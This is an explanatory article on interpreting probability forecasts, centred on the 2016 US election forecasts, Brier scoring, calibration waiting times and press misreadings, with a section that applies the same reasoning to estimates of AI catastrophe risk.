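# Lessons from misread election and weather forecasts for communicating AI risk estimates

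## What a probability forecast says and what one outcome can show

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, not whether it will. Weather services issue these forecasts for rain, election forecasters for candidates' chances of winning, and AI researchers now issue them for catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. A forecaster who gives events a 30% chance expects about three in ten of them to happen, yet many people conclude that the forecaster was wrong when the less likely outcome occurs. Arithmetic largely determines how much a single outcome can count for or against a stated probability, and most people who argue about this have the 2016 US presidential election in mind.

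### Election day 2016

On the morning of the election, November 8, 2016, the prominent forecasters all had Hillary Clinton as the favorite. FiveThirtyEight gave her a 71.4% chance of winning and Donald Trump 28.6%, according to The Independent's *Final forecast from Nate Silver's 538 ups Clinton's chances of victory*. Other forecasters were much more confident. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Crane and Martin, 2017) lists 98% from the Huffington Post, 99% from the Princeton Election Consortium, and both 91% and 85% from the New York Times. Trump won by 306 electoral votes to 232. According to The Conversation's *US election final results*, his margin was 1.2% or less in Florida, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and Clinton would have won by 307 to 231 with those four states.

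Whether the forecasters were wrong depends on what their percentages meant. Crane and Martin explain that Silver's team at FiveThirtyEight ran a mathematical model of the election many times, and Clinton won about 72% of the runs. That figure is a frequency within the model. Nobody can rerun the real election, and a model with a bad assumption will produce frequencies that match nothing outside it. Crane and Martin illustrate this with an urn of 100 balls, half of them blue. A blue draw is unremarkable to someone who knows the mixture, but someone who assumes that only one ball is blue will call it improbable solely because of that assumption.

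The usual way to relate stated chances to real events is calibration, the match between those chances and how often the events happen. For example, events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts. A calibrated forecaster who gives Clinton a 71% chance of winning should expect the favorite to lose a little more than one in four comparable races.

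Readers can also easily confuse a candidate's chance of winning with the candidate's expected share of the vote. A 60% vote share is a landslide, but a candidate with a 60% chance of winning is in a race that is close to a tie. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the race between Joe Biden and Trump. A forecaster expects Biden to get 54% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and Biden needs 51.7% to carry the Electoral College. That threshold is 1.15 standard deviations below the expected share, so under a normal distribution his chance of winning is 87.5%. If the expected share were half a point lower, his chance would be 81.6%. Nobody can forecast a national vote to within half a point, so two forecasters whose win probabilities differ by six points may not really disagree.

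People made the opposite mistake in 2024, when the best-known forecasters gave Trump and Kamala Harris about even chances and Trump then won all seven swing states. Ben Recht and Leif Weatherby wrote that the forecasters had given up, and that the result "was supposed to be razor thin". Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who helped build The Economist's forecast, disagreed. In *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up*, Gelman (2025) wrote that an even chance concerns who will win, not the margin. Before the vote, Silver had warned that an ordinary polling error of about 3 points could give one candidate all seven states. Elliott Morris, then running FiveThirtyEight, had calculated that a repeat of the 2020 polling error would give all seven to Trump.

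People who work on AI make a similar forecast, informally called p(doom), which is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term started as shorthand among researchers and online writers and reached the newspapers in 2023. A p(doom) may cover the next ten years or the whole century, and some people mean literal extinction while others include any permanent loss of human control. As with Clinton's 71%, the event happens once or never. A reader has to find out what a given p(doom) refers to, and then ask what could show it to be mistaken.

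### Scoring one forecast

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters who know how their superiors will grade them may play to the grading and write down something other than what they believe. The remedy that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed is still the usual way to score a probability. For a single event the Brier score is

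(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated chance and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier's own version added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 and came to exactly double.) Since Clinton lost, the outcome is 0 and each forecaster's score is just the square of the chance they gave to a Clinton win.

| Chance given to Clinton | Score after Clinton's loss | Score if Clinton had won |
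|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 71% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 85% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

Everyone who favored Clinton scored worse than a coin flip would have. But a person who knew nothing about politics and gave Clinton 5% out of dislike would have scored 0.0025 and beaten every professional. The score on a single event only ranks people by how much probability they put on what happened, so we can't tell a lucky guess from knowledge.

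The merit of the score shows up in averages. Let q be the real chance of the event and p the chance that a forecaster states. The forecaster's expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can avoid it. The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters who want a low score do best to state the chance they believe in. If Clinton's real chance had been 71%, someone who said so would average 0.21 over many such elections, someone who said 50% would average 0.25, and someone who said 99% would average 0.28. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself", though it takes many forecasts for this overconfidence to show in the scores.

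### What Trump's win could show

A single outcome can still help a reader judge between two forecasts, and how much it helps depends on the probability each gave to that outcome. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about a 29% chance of winning and the Princeton Election Consortium gave him 1%, so his win was about 29 times more probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast. By Bayes' rule, the reader's odds between the two forecasts after the election are the odds before it multiplied by that ratio. A reader who had found them equally credible should have ended at 29 to 1, or about 97%, in favor of FiveThirtyEight. Even a reader who started at 10 to 1 in favor of Princeton should have ended at almost 3 to 1 in favor of FiveThirtyEight.

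The result is much weaker evidence for the 71% forecast over the 85% one. They gave the actual outcome chances of 29% and 15%, so a reader who started at even odds between the forecasts would move to about 2 to 1 in favor of the first. Gelman (2024), in *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?*, compares them using rounded figures, 30% for Trump at FiveThirtyEight and 15% at the New York Times. The 30% looks better in hindsight, but Gelman calls the election "just one roll of the dice", and things with a 15% chance happen about one time in six.

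The result also does not show that 71% was right. It favors a forecast that gave each candidate 50% over FiveThirtyEight's by a ratio of 1.7, and it favors a forecast that gave Trump 100% by a ratio of 3.4. No rival forecast could gain more than that on FiveThirtyEight, whatever the true chance was, because nobody can put more than 100% on an outcome. Against a forecast that gave Clinton 99%, the maximum ratio is 100.

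The confident forecasters would have gained little credibility from a Clinton win. A win was 1.4 times as probable under a 99% forecast as under a 71% one, so a reader who had considered the two forecasts equally credible would have moved only to 58:42 in favor of the 99% one. Someone who habitually says 99% when 71% would be right can therefore look slightly better than a careful rival for several elections, until one upset leaves them with a much worse record.

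People had reasons to doubt a 99% forecast before election day. Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, suggests that such forecasts can come from giving too little weight to nonsampling error, the kind of polling error that does not shrink as pollsters interview more people. Statisticians had been measuring that kind of error for decades. Crane and Martin would judge a forecast only by what could be known beforehand, namely whether the data were relevant, whether the model was sound, and whether the prediction followed from it. They argue that if the only reason to trust a method is that it has worked, its users have no reason left to trust it when it fails. They want forecasters to make a prediction only when its chance of being wrong is below a set threshold, and they think a forecaster at 72% could reasonably declare the race too close to call. Doing so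 would have spared FiveThirtyEight some criticism in 2016, but it would also have hidden from readers the difference between a 52% chance and a 72% chance.

### How many elections it would take

One election is too few to test a forecaster's calibration, and Gelman and colleagues illustrate how slowly more evidence accumulates. A calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance expects seven to happen, but the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so anything from five to nine would be consistent with good calibration. Ten presidential elections take forty years. FiveThirtyEight published a calibration chart based on hundreds of thousands of its predictions, but Gelman and colleagues point out that most were daily updates on the same races, in a handful of election years.

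Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, compared a forecaster who calls the winner correctly with some fixed probability to a pundit who flips a coin. They calculated how many elections it would take for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of holding the better record. They chose assumptions that make the difference easy to detect: the forecaster's skill never changes, the pundit learns nothing from the forecaster, and each election is independent of the last. Each election then yields as much information as possible, so the true waiting times are longer.

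| Winners the forecaster calls correctly | Elections needed to beat the coin-flipper's record | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75% row corresponds to FiveThirtyEight's record at the time, three winners out of four. After one election, such a forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the coin-flipper, a 12.5% chance of being behind and a 50% chance of being level. A good part of the wait comes from the 95% requirement. Some readers would accept a chance of a little over 80%, which by the same binomial arithmetic the forecaster reaches after ten elections, though that still takes forty years.

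Grimmer and colleagues then considered forecasters who state probabilities rather than only call winners. They supposed that the favorite has an 89% chance of winning every election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Biden in 2020, and that one forecaster knows this and always says 89%. That forecaster needs 28 years to reach the required 95% probability of beating a rival who always says 50% on the Brier score. It takes 204 years if the rival always says 75%, 492 years for 80%, and 2,588 years for 85%.

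The last figure follows from how the Brier score compares forecasters. A forecaster who always gives the favorite an 89% chance leads one who always says 85% exactly when favorites have won more than 87% of the elections so far, the midpoint of the two forecasts. The true rate is 89%, only two points above that midpoint. After a hundred elections, which take four centuries, the observed rate still has a standard error of about three points, so the better forecaster could easily be behind.

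### Why fifty states help so little

Forecasters predict every state as well as the national winner, but an election does not give about fifty independent tests of a forecast, because errors in different states can share a cause. In 2016, polls in several midwestern states overstated Clinton's support by several points, partly because they reached too many highly educated voters. A forecaster who trusted those polls made the same mistake in each of those states.

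Grimmer and colleagues put this into a formula. Let N be the number of states, T the number of elections, σ² the variance of a single right-or-wrong call, and ρ the correlation between the calls in any two states in the same year. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

Adding states shrinks the left-hand term, but the right-hand term doesn't depend on N, so only more elections can reduce it. If ρ is 0.5, fifty states carry about as much information as two independent tests. If ρ is 0.1, they carry about as much as eight or nine, and no number of added counties and precincts would raise that above ten. Smaller units also have more similar errors, which raises ρ. Most states don't test a forecaster's skill anyway, because their winners are easy to predict, as in Wyoming. A forecaster can also do better than a rival on the average state and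 worse on the national winner, because the national result depends on a few large, close states.

To test this under more realistic conditions, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and used it to simulate up to 4,000 years of elections, with realistic correlations between states. They measured how long it took for other published forecasts to score reliably worse than a forecaster who knew the true model. On state-by-state Brier scores, it took 84 years for The Economist's 2020 forecast and 56 years for FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast. On the average error in predicted electoral votes, The Economist's forecast was still indistinguishable from the true model when the simulation ended. State results can therefore shorten the wait from millennia to a human lifetime or so, but only if political conditions stay the same during that time.

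### Gelman's reply

Gelman accepts the mathematics but objects that Grimmer and colleagues compared the forecaster with the coin-flipper on wins and losses alone, when forecasters also predict the margin. Ronald Reagan won about 60% of the two-party vote in 1984, and models built on the economy and incumbency could predict a landslide of roughly that size. A pundit who gave Reagan a 50% chance would have been ridiculous, and one election was enough to show it. Gelman concedes that a coin flip would not have looked bad in the close races of 2000, 2004, 2012, 2016 and 2020. But on his account, the long waiting times come from discarding information and assuming that all elections will be as close as recent ones.

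Gelman's post also includes comments from other forecasters. Morris noted that a coin-flipping monkey does not know that Wyoming votes Republican, and proposed a tougher opponent, a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time. The economist Rajiv Sethi, who tests forecasts by having an imaginary trader bet according to them in prediction markets, suspected that a coin-flipping trader would lose very large sums.

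Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who started in 1980 and called 85% of winners would not clearly outperform the coin-flipper until 2028, and would take even longer to outperform a pundit who can spot a landslide. That reply again scores forecasters by how many winners they pick, so it does not answer the objection. Gelman has the stronger argument on the narrow question of coin flips.

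Gelman agrees that election results can rule out wild forecasts, such as the 99% chance of a Clinton win, but cannot rank the reasonable ones. He writes that "there's just no way to know" which is best among The Economist's model and its competitors. Westwood points out that people deferred to FiveThirtyEight in 2016 because it had done well in 2008 and 2012, but a coin-flipper has a one-in-four chance of calling two elections in a row correctly.

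Gelman gives several reasons to publish forecasts even though nobody can rank them. Models of this kind established that US presidential elections are predictable to within a few points before the campaign has properly begun, which is a finding about American politics. Journalists, gamblers and campaign staff will combine polls into forecasts whatever statisticians do, and Gelman borrows a remark attributed to the baseball analyst Bill James, that the alternative to good statistics is bad statistics. A model can also calm people down. By Gelman's rule of thumb, a change of ten percentage points in a candidate's chance of winning corresponds to a swing of only 0.4 points in the national vote, well below what any poll can detect, so a reader who understands this can ignore most of a campaign's daily excitement. The work also costs little, since forecasting teams are small and pollsters spend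 far more.

Grimmer and colleagues accept that the models are useful for research and that averaging polls is sensible, but they dispute the step from there to a published probability. They argue that if nobody can ever check the output, nobody can know whether the percentages correspond to anything, or whether a move from 55% to 60% is any more real than a television pundit's hunch. Gelman thinks this is slightly overstated but basically agrees. The remaining defense is that readers can trust such a number as much as the reasoning behind it deserves, though the forecaster's record will add little evidence for a very long time.

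### The same arithmetic for AI

Suppose two experts agree on what would count as an AI catastrophe, but one gives it a 10% chance by a certain date and the other gives it 1%. A government might reasonably act very differently depending on which expert it believed. If the date passes safely, the first expert had put 90% on that outcome and the second had put 99% on it. A reader who started with even odds between them should now favor the 1% forecast by 0.99 to 0.90, or about 52:48. The experts' Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, both excellent. If they repeated these forecasts every decade, and each decade were an independent trial, it would take 31 safe decades to bring the odds to 95:5 in favor of the 1% forecast.

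The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), about a 2022 forecasting tournament. Domain experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate records in such tournaments, gave 0.4%. If humanity survives until 2100, someone who started with even odds between the two estimates would move to about 49:51, slightly favoring the superforecasters.

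A catastrophe would be far more informative, favoring the 10% expert over the 1% expert by 10 to 1. But if it were extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts, and a smaller catastrophe would settle the argument too late for the forecast to be useful. Alexander considers whether forecasters might be biased toward low numbers because no one could receive money or praise for correctly predicting extinction. The organizers had tried to prevent this by rewarding other things, such as persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller, earlier disasters.

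High forecasts are easier to test, for the same reason that the 99% forecasts for Clinton were. If someone gives a 90% chance of catastrophe by a certain date and the date passes without one, the odds that this person is right rather than the 1% expert fall from even to about 9:91. The test requires a date, because a safe year is only weak evidence against a 90% forecast with no deadline, and the forecaster can keep repeating it indefinitely.

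Gelman got around the shortage of elections by scoring the margin, which is informative even when the winner was never in doubt. Extinction has no margin, so the closest substitute is to score the same people on smaller and earlier events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose doing this with clusters of early-warning indicators. Each indicator should resolve within a few years, correlate strongly with the long-run danger, and overlap as little as possible with the others. Where no such indicator exists, they propose reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of proven forecasters each try to predict the other team's median forecast. The teams learn their scores within days, even on a question about the next 25 years.

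Reciprocal scoring may well encourage careful work, but it measures agreement with other forecasters, so it cannot detect a mistake they all share. Karger and colleagues themselves call such measures imperfect proxies. Nor can it show which of two groups to believe when they still disagree after discussion, as specialists and superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

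An early indicator can help show which of two people is closer to the truth only if they gave it different probabilities, because the evidence depends on the ratio between those probabilities, as it did in the comparison of 71% with 99%. In the same tournament, the organizers asked both groups how well AI systems would score on three benchmarks by 2030. The specialists and the superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, so those scores will provide almost no evidence about which group was closer to the truth on extinction.

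## The 2016 election forecasts in the press, before and after

The best-known forecasters of 2016 largely agreed about the polls but disagreed widely about Clinton's chances of winning. Their final estimates ranged from 71% at FiveThirtyEight to 99% at the Princeton Election Consortium, a site run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang. Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016) pointed out that these two forecasters both had her about 3 points ahead nationally. They also expected her to win almost the same number of electoral votes, 302 at FiveThirtyEight and 307 at Princeton. They disagreed about how far the polls could be off.

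### Similar polls, different odds

To turn a lead into a chance of winning, a forecaster has to assume how large polling errors tend to be. Three days after the vote, Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) reconstructed two simplified models of a state like Michigan, where Clinton led by about 3.5 points. One gave her a 70% chance and the other 99%. Under a normal curve, the first figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.7 points and the second to about 1.5. If every poll of the state overstated her lead by 4 points, correcting for that lowers her chance to 47% in the first model and 37% in the second. Quanta's columnist counted this against both models, since both would then have favored Trump. But nobody knew about the 4-point error beforehand, and the first model gave Clinton a lower chance than the second because it allowed for errors of that size.

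The chance of an upset also depends on whether states share polling errors. Suppose a trailing candidate needs three states and has a 20% chance in each. The chance of winning all three is 0.8% if the states' polling errors are independent, but 20% if one error affects all three equally. After the election, FiveThirtyEight's founder, Nate Silver, told the radio program On the Media that the site's model linked similar states, so that if Michigan's polls were wrong, Wisconsin's and Pennsylvania's might be too. Reuters had given Clinton a 90% chance of winning, which Quartz attributed to leaving out such links.

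Shared errors can come from choices pollsters make after the interviews. The day after the election, Andrew Gelman (2016) recalled on his blog a Florida poll that several analysts had analyzed separately the month before. Gelman's team adjusted for party registration and had Trump ahead by 1 point, while the others had Clinton ahead by 1 to 4 points. A poll's published margin of error doesn't cover such choices.

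In Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*, Drew Linzer, a rival forecaster who had given Trump about 12%, explained why FiveThirtyEight's figure for Trump was higher. Every poll-based model's best estimate had Clinton carrying the same states, he wrote, but FiveThirtyEight trusted the polls less. That widened the range of plausible results in both directions and pulled her chance toward 50%. The polls turned out to be far off, with Trump's margin across all the states on average 5 points better than Linzer's polling averages had indicated.

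### How Wang reached 99%

Two days before the election, Wang (2016) published the calculation in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* He took the median poll in each state, with its standard error, and combined the states into a distribution of electoral votes. From this he computed what he called the Meta-Margin, which is how far all the polls would have to shift together to produce a toss-up. It was 2.6 points in Clinton's favor.

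The remaining step was to estimate how far the whole set of polls might be off. In past elections Wang's final snapshot had landed within a few electoral votes of the result, so he assumed an error of less than one point. He described the errors with a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve that makes big misses more likely than the normal curve does. Choosing that one parameter, he wrote, was "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly". With a 2.6-point lead, the t-distribution gives these chances:

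| Assumed error in the polls as a whole | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
| 0.8 points | 98% |
| 1.1 points | 95% |
| 2 points | 86% |
| 5 points | 68% |

Wang wrote that he would have to assume an error of around 5 points to be as uncertain as FiveThirtyEight, and that he knew of no previous error that large against the front-runner. In an update to the post, he accepted that an error of 1.1 points, which gave a 95% chance of a Clinton win, was more reasonable than his own setting. He left the forecast alone because changing it so late "would not be kosher". The difference hardly mattered for his purpose of telling volunteers where to work, because he considered the presidency settled at either 91% or 99% and sent readers to Senate and House races instead. It mattered more to readers who wanted to know how surprised to be by a Trump win.

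Wang also thought he had accounted for shared error. He tracked the Meta-Margin through the campaign and used its changes to estimate how far the states could move together. That method can't detect a constant error. If every poll overstates Clinton by 2 points from May to November, the average can be steady and still be wrong. In an email about his 2020 plans, which he posted on the Princeton Election Consortium site, Wang compared such an error to a scale that shows a weight when nothing is on it. He had set the allowance for it below one point in May 2016 and neglected to revisit it.

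With a 2-point allowance, Wang wrote, Clinton's chance would have been 68%, "which seems about right". But that calculation starts from a Meta-Margin of 1.1 points, well below the 2.6 in the post from two days before the vote. With a lead of 2.6 points, the same allowance gives 86%, which is close to the 85% in The New York Times (2016) and still far from FiveThirtyEight's forecast.

The Huffington Post (now HuffPost) forecast opened in early October by giving Clinton an 84% chance of winning, and it later reached 98%. Natalie Jackson, who built the model, later explained in an article for the Center for Politics that its main allowance for uncertainty was the number of days left until the election. Clinton's chance therefore rose as the election approached, even while some polls showed the race tightening. Jackson had resisted adding other sources of error because they seemed subjective.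 She now thinks that a forecaster who insists on being purely data-driven will underestimate error.

### Before the vote: too uncertain

In the last days of the campaign, journalists attacked FiveThirtyEight's forecast. On November 5 the Huffington Post published an article by Ryan Grim, its Washington bureau chief, accusing Silver of "making a mockery of the very forecasting industry that he popularized". FiveThirtyEight adjusted polls before using them in its model, partly by comparing each one with the same firm's earlier polls. In one Florida poll, the adjustment turned a 1-point Clinton lead into a 3-point Trump lead. Grim called this punditry dressed up as mathematics. According to The New Republic (2016), Silver swore repeatedly in his reply and said the adjustments were "what works best empirically".

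Grim also argued that Trump could win only if all the polls were off by 3 points in the same direction. He conceded that the polls had erred together in 2012, when the error favored Obama, and in 2014, when it favored Republicans, but said the next such error could just as easily favor Clinton. This supports Silver's position better than his own, because a 2% chance for Trump requires such errors to be rare, and Grim had cited two in a row. If shared errors of 3 points occurred in four elections out of ten, for example, and half of them hurt the leader, a candidate with a 3-point lead would lose about one time in five.

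A statistician in HuffPost compared FiveThirtyEight's model to "an animal with no bones", and Paste's *Nate Silver's Rationale on Trump is Inherently Misguided* (2016) objected that the model gave credence to "far too many scenarios". A popular Daily Kos post of November 6 offered five reasons why Silver was wrong and Wang was right. The next day a headline in Wired named Wang, rather than Silver, as the data hero of the election. The Washington Examiner's *Why Everyone Was Surprised By the Election Results* quotes the headlines of both. Wang was milder than these critics. He thought the charge that FiveThirtyEight favored Trump was probably wrong, and suspected that a model with so many parameters accumulates uncertainty and shifts its forecast away from whoever is leading.

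Journalists who used no model could be more certain than any of the modelers. On October 18, The Washington Post published a story by the analyst Stuart Rothenberg headlined "Trump's path to an electoral college victory isn't narrow. It's nonexistent" (The Washington Times, 2016). The New York Times, by contrast, wrote on its forecast page that Clinton was about as likely to lose as a professional kicker is to miss a 37-yard field goal, which football viewers have seen happen.

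### After the vote: all wrong together

After Trump won, much of the coverage made no distinction between forecasts that gave Clinton a 71% chance and those that gave her 99%. TheWrap's *How the Hell Were the Polls So Wrong About Donald Trump?* gave FiveThirtyEight's 71.4% as an example of how "America was duped by unreliable polls". The political site IVN included FiveThirtyEight among the models it called "fundamentally 'broken'". The Washington Times wrote that FiveThirtyEight's Nate Silver had "confidently predicted a Clinton victory". According to Literary Hub, two technology reporters at The New York Times scolded the forecasters on November 10 in an article headlined "How Data Failed Us in Calling an Election".

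Quanta's columnist assessed the forecasts before and after the election on the same web page. On election morning, he wrote that he saw no evidence for as much uncertainty as FiveThirtyEight assumed, and he advised readers to discard the FiveThirtyEight and Princeton forecasts as outliers and average the rest. The next day, he wrote that none of the models' state predictions were "even remotely in the ballpark", though he conceded that one could charitably say the result was not incompatible with FiveThirtyEight's model.

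Some people drew the distinction at once. On election night, Grim apologized to Silver in a tweet: "there was far more uncertainty than we were accounting for" (Meyer, 2016, *HuffPo Staffer Apologizes to Nate Silver*). *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, plotted FiveThirtyEight's ranges against the results and found one miss in sixteen, about what 95% intervals should produce. This is weaker support than it looks, because the states share errors. Wang had promised to eat a bug if Trump won, and did so on live television. He told The New Republic that "I was most extreme".

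Articles like these show what journalists published, and their dates show that the attacks on FiveThirtyEight's caution came before anyone knew the result. They are poor evidence of what readers understood, because a person can read "98%" and still expect a close race, or never see a forecast at all. People also save the striking headlines, which may not be typical of what readers saw. In an interview with Pazzanese (2017), *Statistician Nate Silver says conventional wisdom, not data, killed 2016 election forecasts*, Silver maintained that the public had been less sure than the press that Clinton would win.

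### Silver's defense

Silver's explanation was that the media has a "probability problem". His September 2017 essay making this case, reported in MPR News' *How did media get election wrong?*, began with Hurricane Irma. When the storm hit Florida that month, the Associated Press posted a tweet that Silver called "ridiculous" and "dangerous", and deleted it the next morning. Forecasters had predicted Irma's sharp right turn near Cuba days in advance, and it made landfall inside the "cone of uncertainty", the area on the map where they expected its center to travel. The eye passed closer to Tampa than to St. Petersburg, but an error of that size was within what they had told people to expect. Many people, including President Trump, still believed that the forecasters had misjudged the storm.

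Silver thought journalists had treated the election the same way. They had reasons for caution in the polls, including that roughly 14% of voters entered the final week undecided or backing a third party. Reporters who could not imagine Trump as president read the same polls as proof that Clinton would win. Silver also argued that people associate numbers with precision and mistake a 70% chance of winning for a 70-to-30 lead.

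Another MPR News piece, *Nate Silver does a victory lap*, argued that Silver "was wrong the entire race" and could deny it only because he had never said that Trump couldn't win. Silver had also favored the Chicago Cubs in the World Series, and by the same logic, the piece argued, he would not have been wrong if Cleveland had won. It suggested that bookmakers would not accept that reasoning.

Bookmakers would probably side with Silver. At fair odds, a bookmaker who gave Trump a 29% chance pays about 2.5 to 1 when he wins, and one who gave him a 1% chance pays 99 to 1. Silver told Pazzanese that anyone who had given Trump a 1% chance should likewise lose reputation. The day before the election, he had tweeted that FiveThirtyEight would look "more right" if Clinton won at most 285 electoral votes or at least 375, and that its rivals would look better if she won between 300 and 350. She won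 232. Silver also did not excuse every upset. In November 2015, without using a model, he had put Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination well below 20%, and he later described that as a plain failure to adjust to the evidence.

Silver said he had no sympathy for journalists who don't understand probability, but had some for the average reader who sees a 30% figure. His defense of the forecast is weaker when it comes to those readers, because an accurate figure does them little good if they can't use it.

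### Jackson's change of mind

Jackson eventually reached that conclusion. But just after the vote, while people on Twitter were calling for her to be fired, she wrote in HuffPost that the model's structure "wasn't the problem". She said the polls had been wrong and she had trusted them too much, and that Silver had been "right to sound the alarm" about errors that all run in one direction.

By 2020, in the Center for Politics article, she had concluded that marketing poll-based probabilities to the general public is "at best a disservice to the audience". Her first reason was that nobody can measure all the error in a poll. Pollsters are trying to sample the voters in a future election, a population that doesn't exist yet, and the ways of reaching people keep changing, so past errors may be a poor guide. Her second was that readers lack the training to interpret a model's output. She had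 tried to explain her own model, and guessed that most people closed the page at the word "Bayesian". She also worried that a forecast above 90% might keep some voters at home. She doubted that the effect was large, but around 80,000 votes in three states had decided the 2016 election.

Jackson objects to promoting the output of these models as a simple number, not to analysts building them for their own sake. Her first reason could be addressed without giving up on publishing forecasts. Quanta's columnist would have preferred to replace the percentages with the familiar seven-point scale that runs from safe for one party to safe for the other. As a fallback, the columnist suggested printing next to each probability what it would become if all the polls were off by 2 or 4 points. Readers of Wang's 99% would then have seen how much of it depended on one assumption about the polls.

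### From 2020 to the 2026 midterms

In 2020 FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden an 89% chance of winning, and he won. Bill Scher notes in the Washington Monthly that the site overstated Biden's national margin by 3.5 points and wrongly favored him in Florida and North Carolina. This national error was larger than in 2016, when FiveThirtyEight had Clinton ahead by 3.6 points and she won the popular vote by 2.1, but Biden's lead was big enough for him to win despite it.

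Scher was writing in September 2024, when Democrats were panicking because Silver, now on his own site, Silver Bulletin, gave Trump a 61% chance of winning. Most other forecasters put Harris's chances in the mid-50s. Scher pointed out that all of them were describing a very close race, and that readers could have learned this from a plain average of polls with less confusion. He wanted the public to give up probability forecasts. But a poll average leaves readers to work out how safe a lead is. Silver thinks people misjudged this in 2016, when they saw Clinton ahead in most states, remembered Obama's similar position four years earlier, and concluded that she would win.

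ABC News closed FiveThirtyEight in March 2025 as part of wider job cuts, two years after Silver left. Other forecasters covered the November 2026 midterms. Political Wire's *Forecasters Favor Democrats to Win House and Senate* (2026) listed three of them a month before the vote.

| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | 93% | 71% |
| FiftyPlusOne | 99% | 72% |
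| Decision Desk HQ | 75% | 54% |

Political Wire's headline is accurate, since all three forecasts favored the Democrats in both chambers. But it uses the same verb for a near coin flip in the Senate and a 99% chance in the House. Silver gave the Democrats a 71% chance of winning the Senate, the same chance he had given Clinton.

Two weeks later The Daily Beast reported that Silver had revised his Senate forecast. In *Nate Silver Makes Bold Call on Democrats' Senate Chances*, Hartley (2026) introduced him as the man who predicted Obama's victory "with startling precision". Neither the headline nor the summary under it gives the new probability. Making a "call" ordinarily means naming a winner, but Silver had updated a percentage, as his site does daily.

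Prediction markets were a second source of forecasts. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. The markets did no better than the modelers in 2016. According to The New Republic, a Clinton contract reached 94 cents on election night and was worth a penny before 2 a.m. Ten years later, Polymarket's *2026 Midterms* page showed "a 60% chance" that the Democrats would sweep both chambers. The same page gave them a 59% chance of winning the Senate, although a sweep includes winning the Senate and so cannot be more likely. The chances it gave for the four possible combinations of House and Senate control added up to 105%. Traders know that such gaps are normal between separately traded contracts, but the page presents the prices to everyone else as chances.

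Other sites republish such prices as forecasts. Election Tracker's *US midterms 2026 (November 3)* page, which has a section for newsrooms, put the Democrats' "probability of controlling the Senate" at 78%. It took this figure from market prices and updated it every few minutes, much faster than pollsters can learn anything new about voters.

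## Experiments on how people read a stated chance

Silver and his critics disagreed about how readers interpret a percentage, but they had little evidence from readers. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) counted how often Americans came across election forecasts in 2016, ran a survey experiment on how people interpret a chance of winning, and then paid people to play a game in which a forecast might discourage them from voting.

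From August 1 to the day before the election, cable news channels mentioned the candidates' chances of winning about 16 times a day. Twitter users linked to the major forecasts 281,661 times, about ten times as often as they linked to the main collections of polls. On the last day of the campaign, the forecasting sites had about half as much traffic as the New York Times website.

The audience for these forecasts leaned left. Westwood and colleagues rated websites by the politics of the people who shared links to them, and every site that published a probability forecast scored as liberal. RealClearPolitics, the only poll aggregator with a conservative audience, published no probabilities. Clinton's supporters were therefore probably more likely than Trump's to see a forecast, which matters for the claim that forecasts kept her voters at home.

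On the night of the 2018 midterms, an error in FiveThirtyEight's live model briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. The odds of a Republican win then rose above 50% on the betting site PredictIt, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Westwood and colleagues take this as a sign that forecasts still influence markets, though traders could also have misread the same early vote counts themselves.

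### One race shown two ways

In the survey experiment, 4,151 members of a national survey panel read about an invented Senate race. Candidate A shared most of the reader's views and was better qualified than candidate B. Some people saw A's projected share of the vote, some saw A's chance of winning, and others saw both. The share ranged from 45% to 55%, which Westwood and colleagues converted into chances of 13% to 87%. Everyone then said how certain they were about who would win, what share of the vote they expected A to get, and how likely they thought A was to win.

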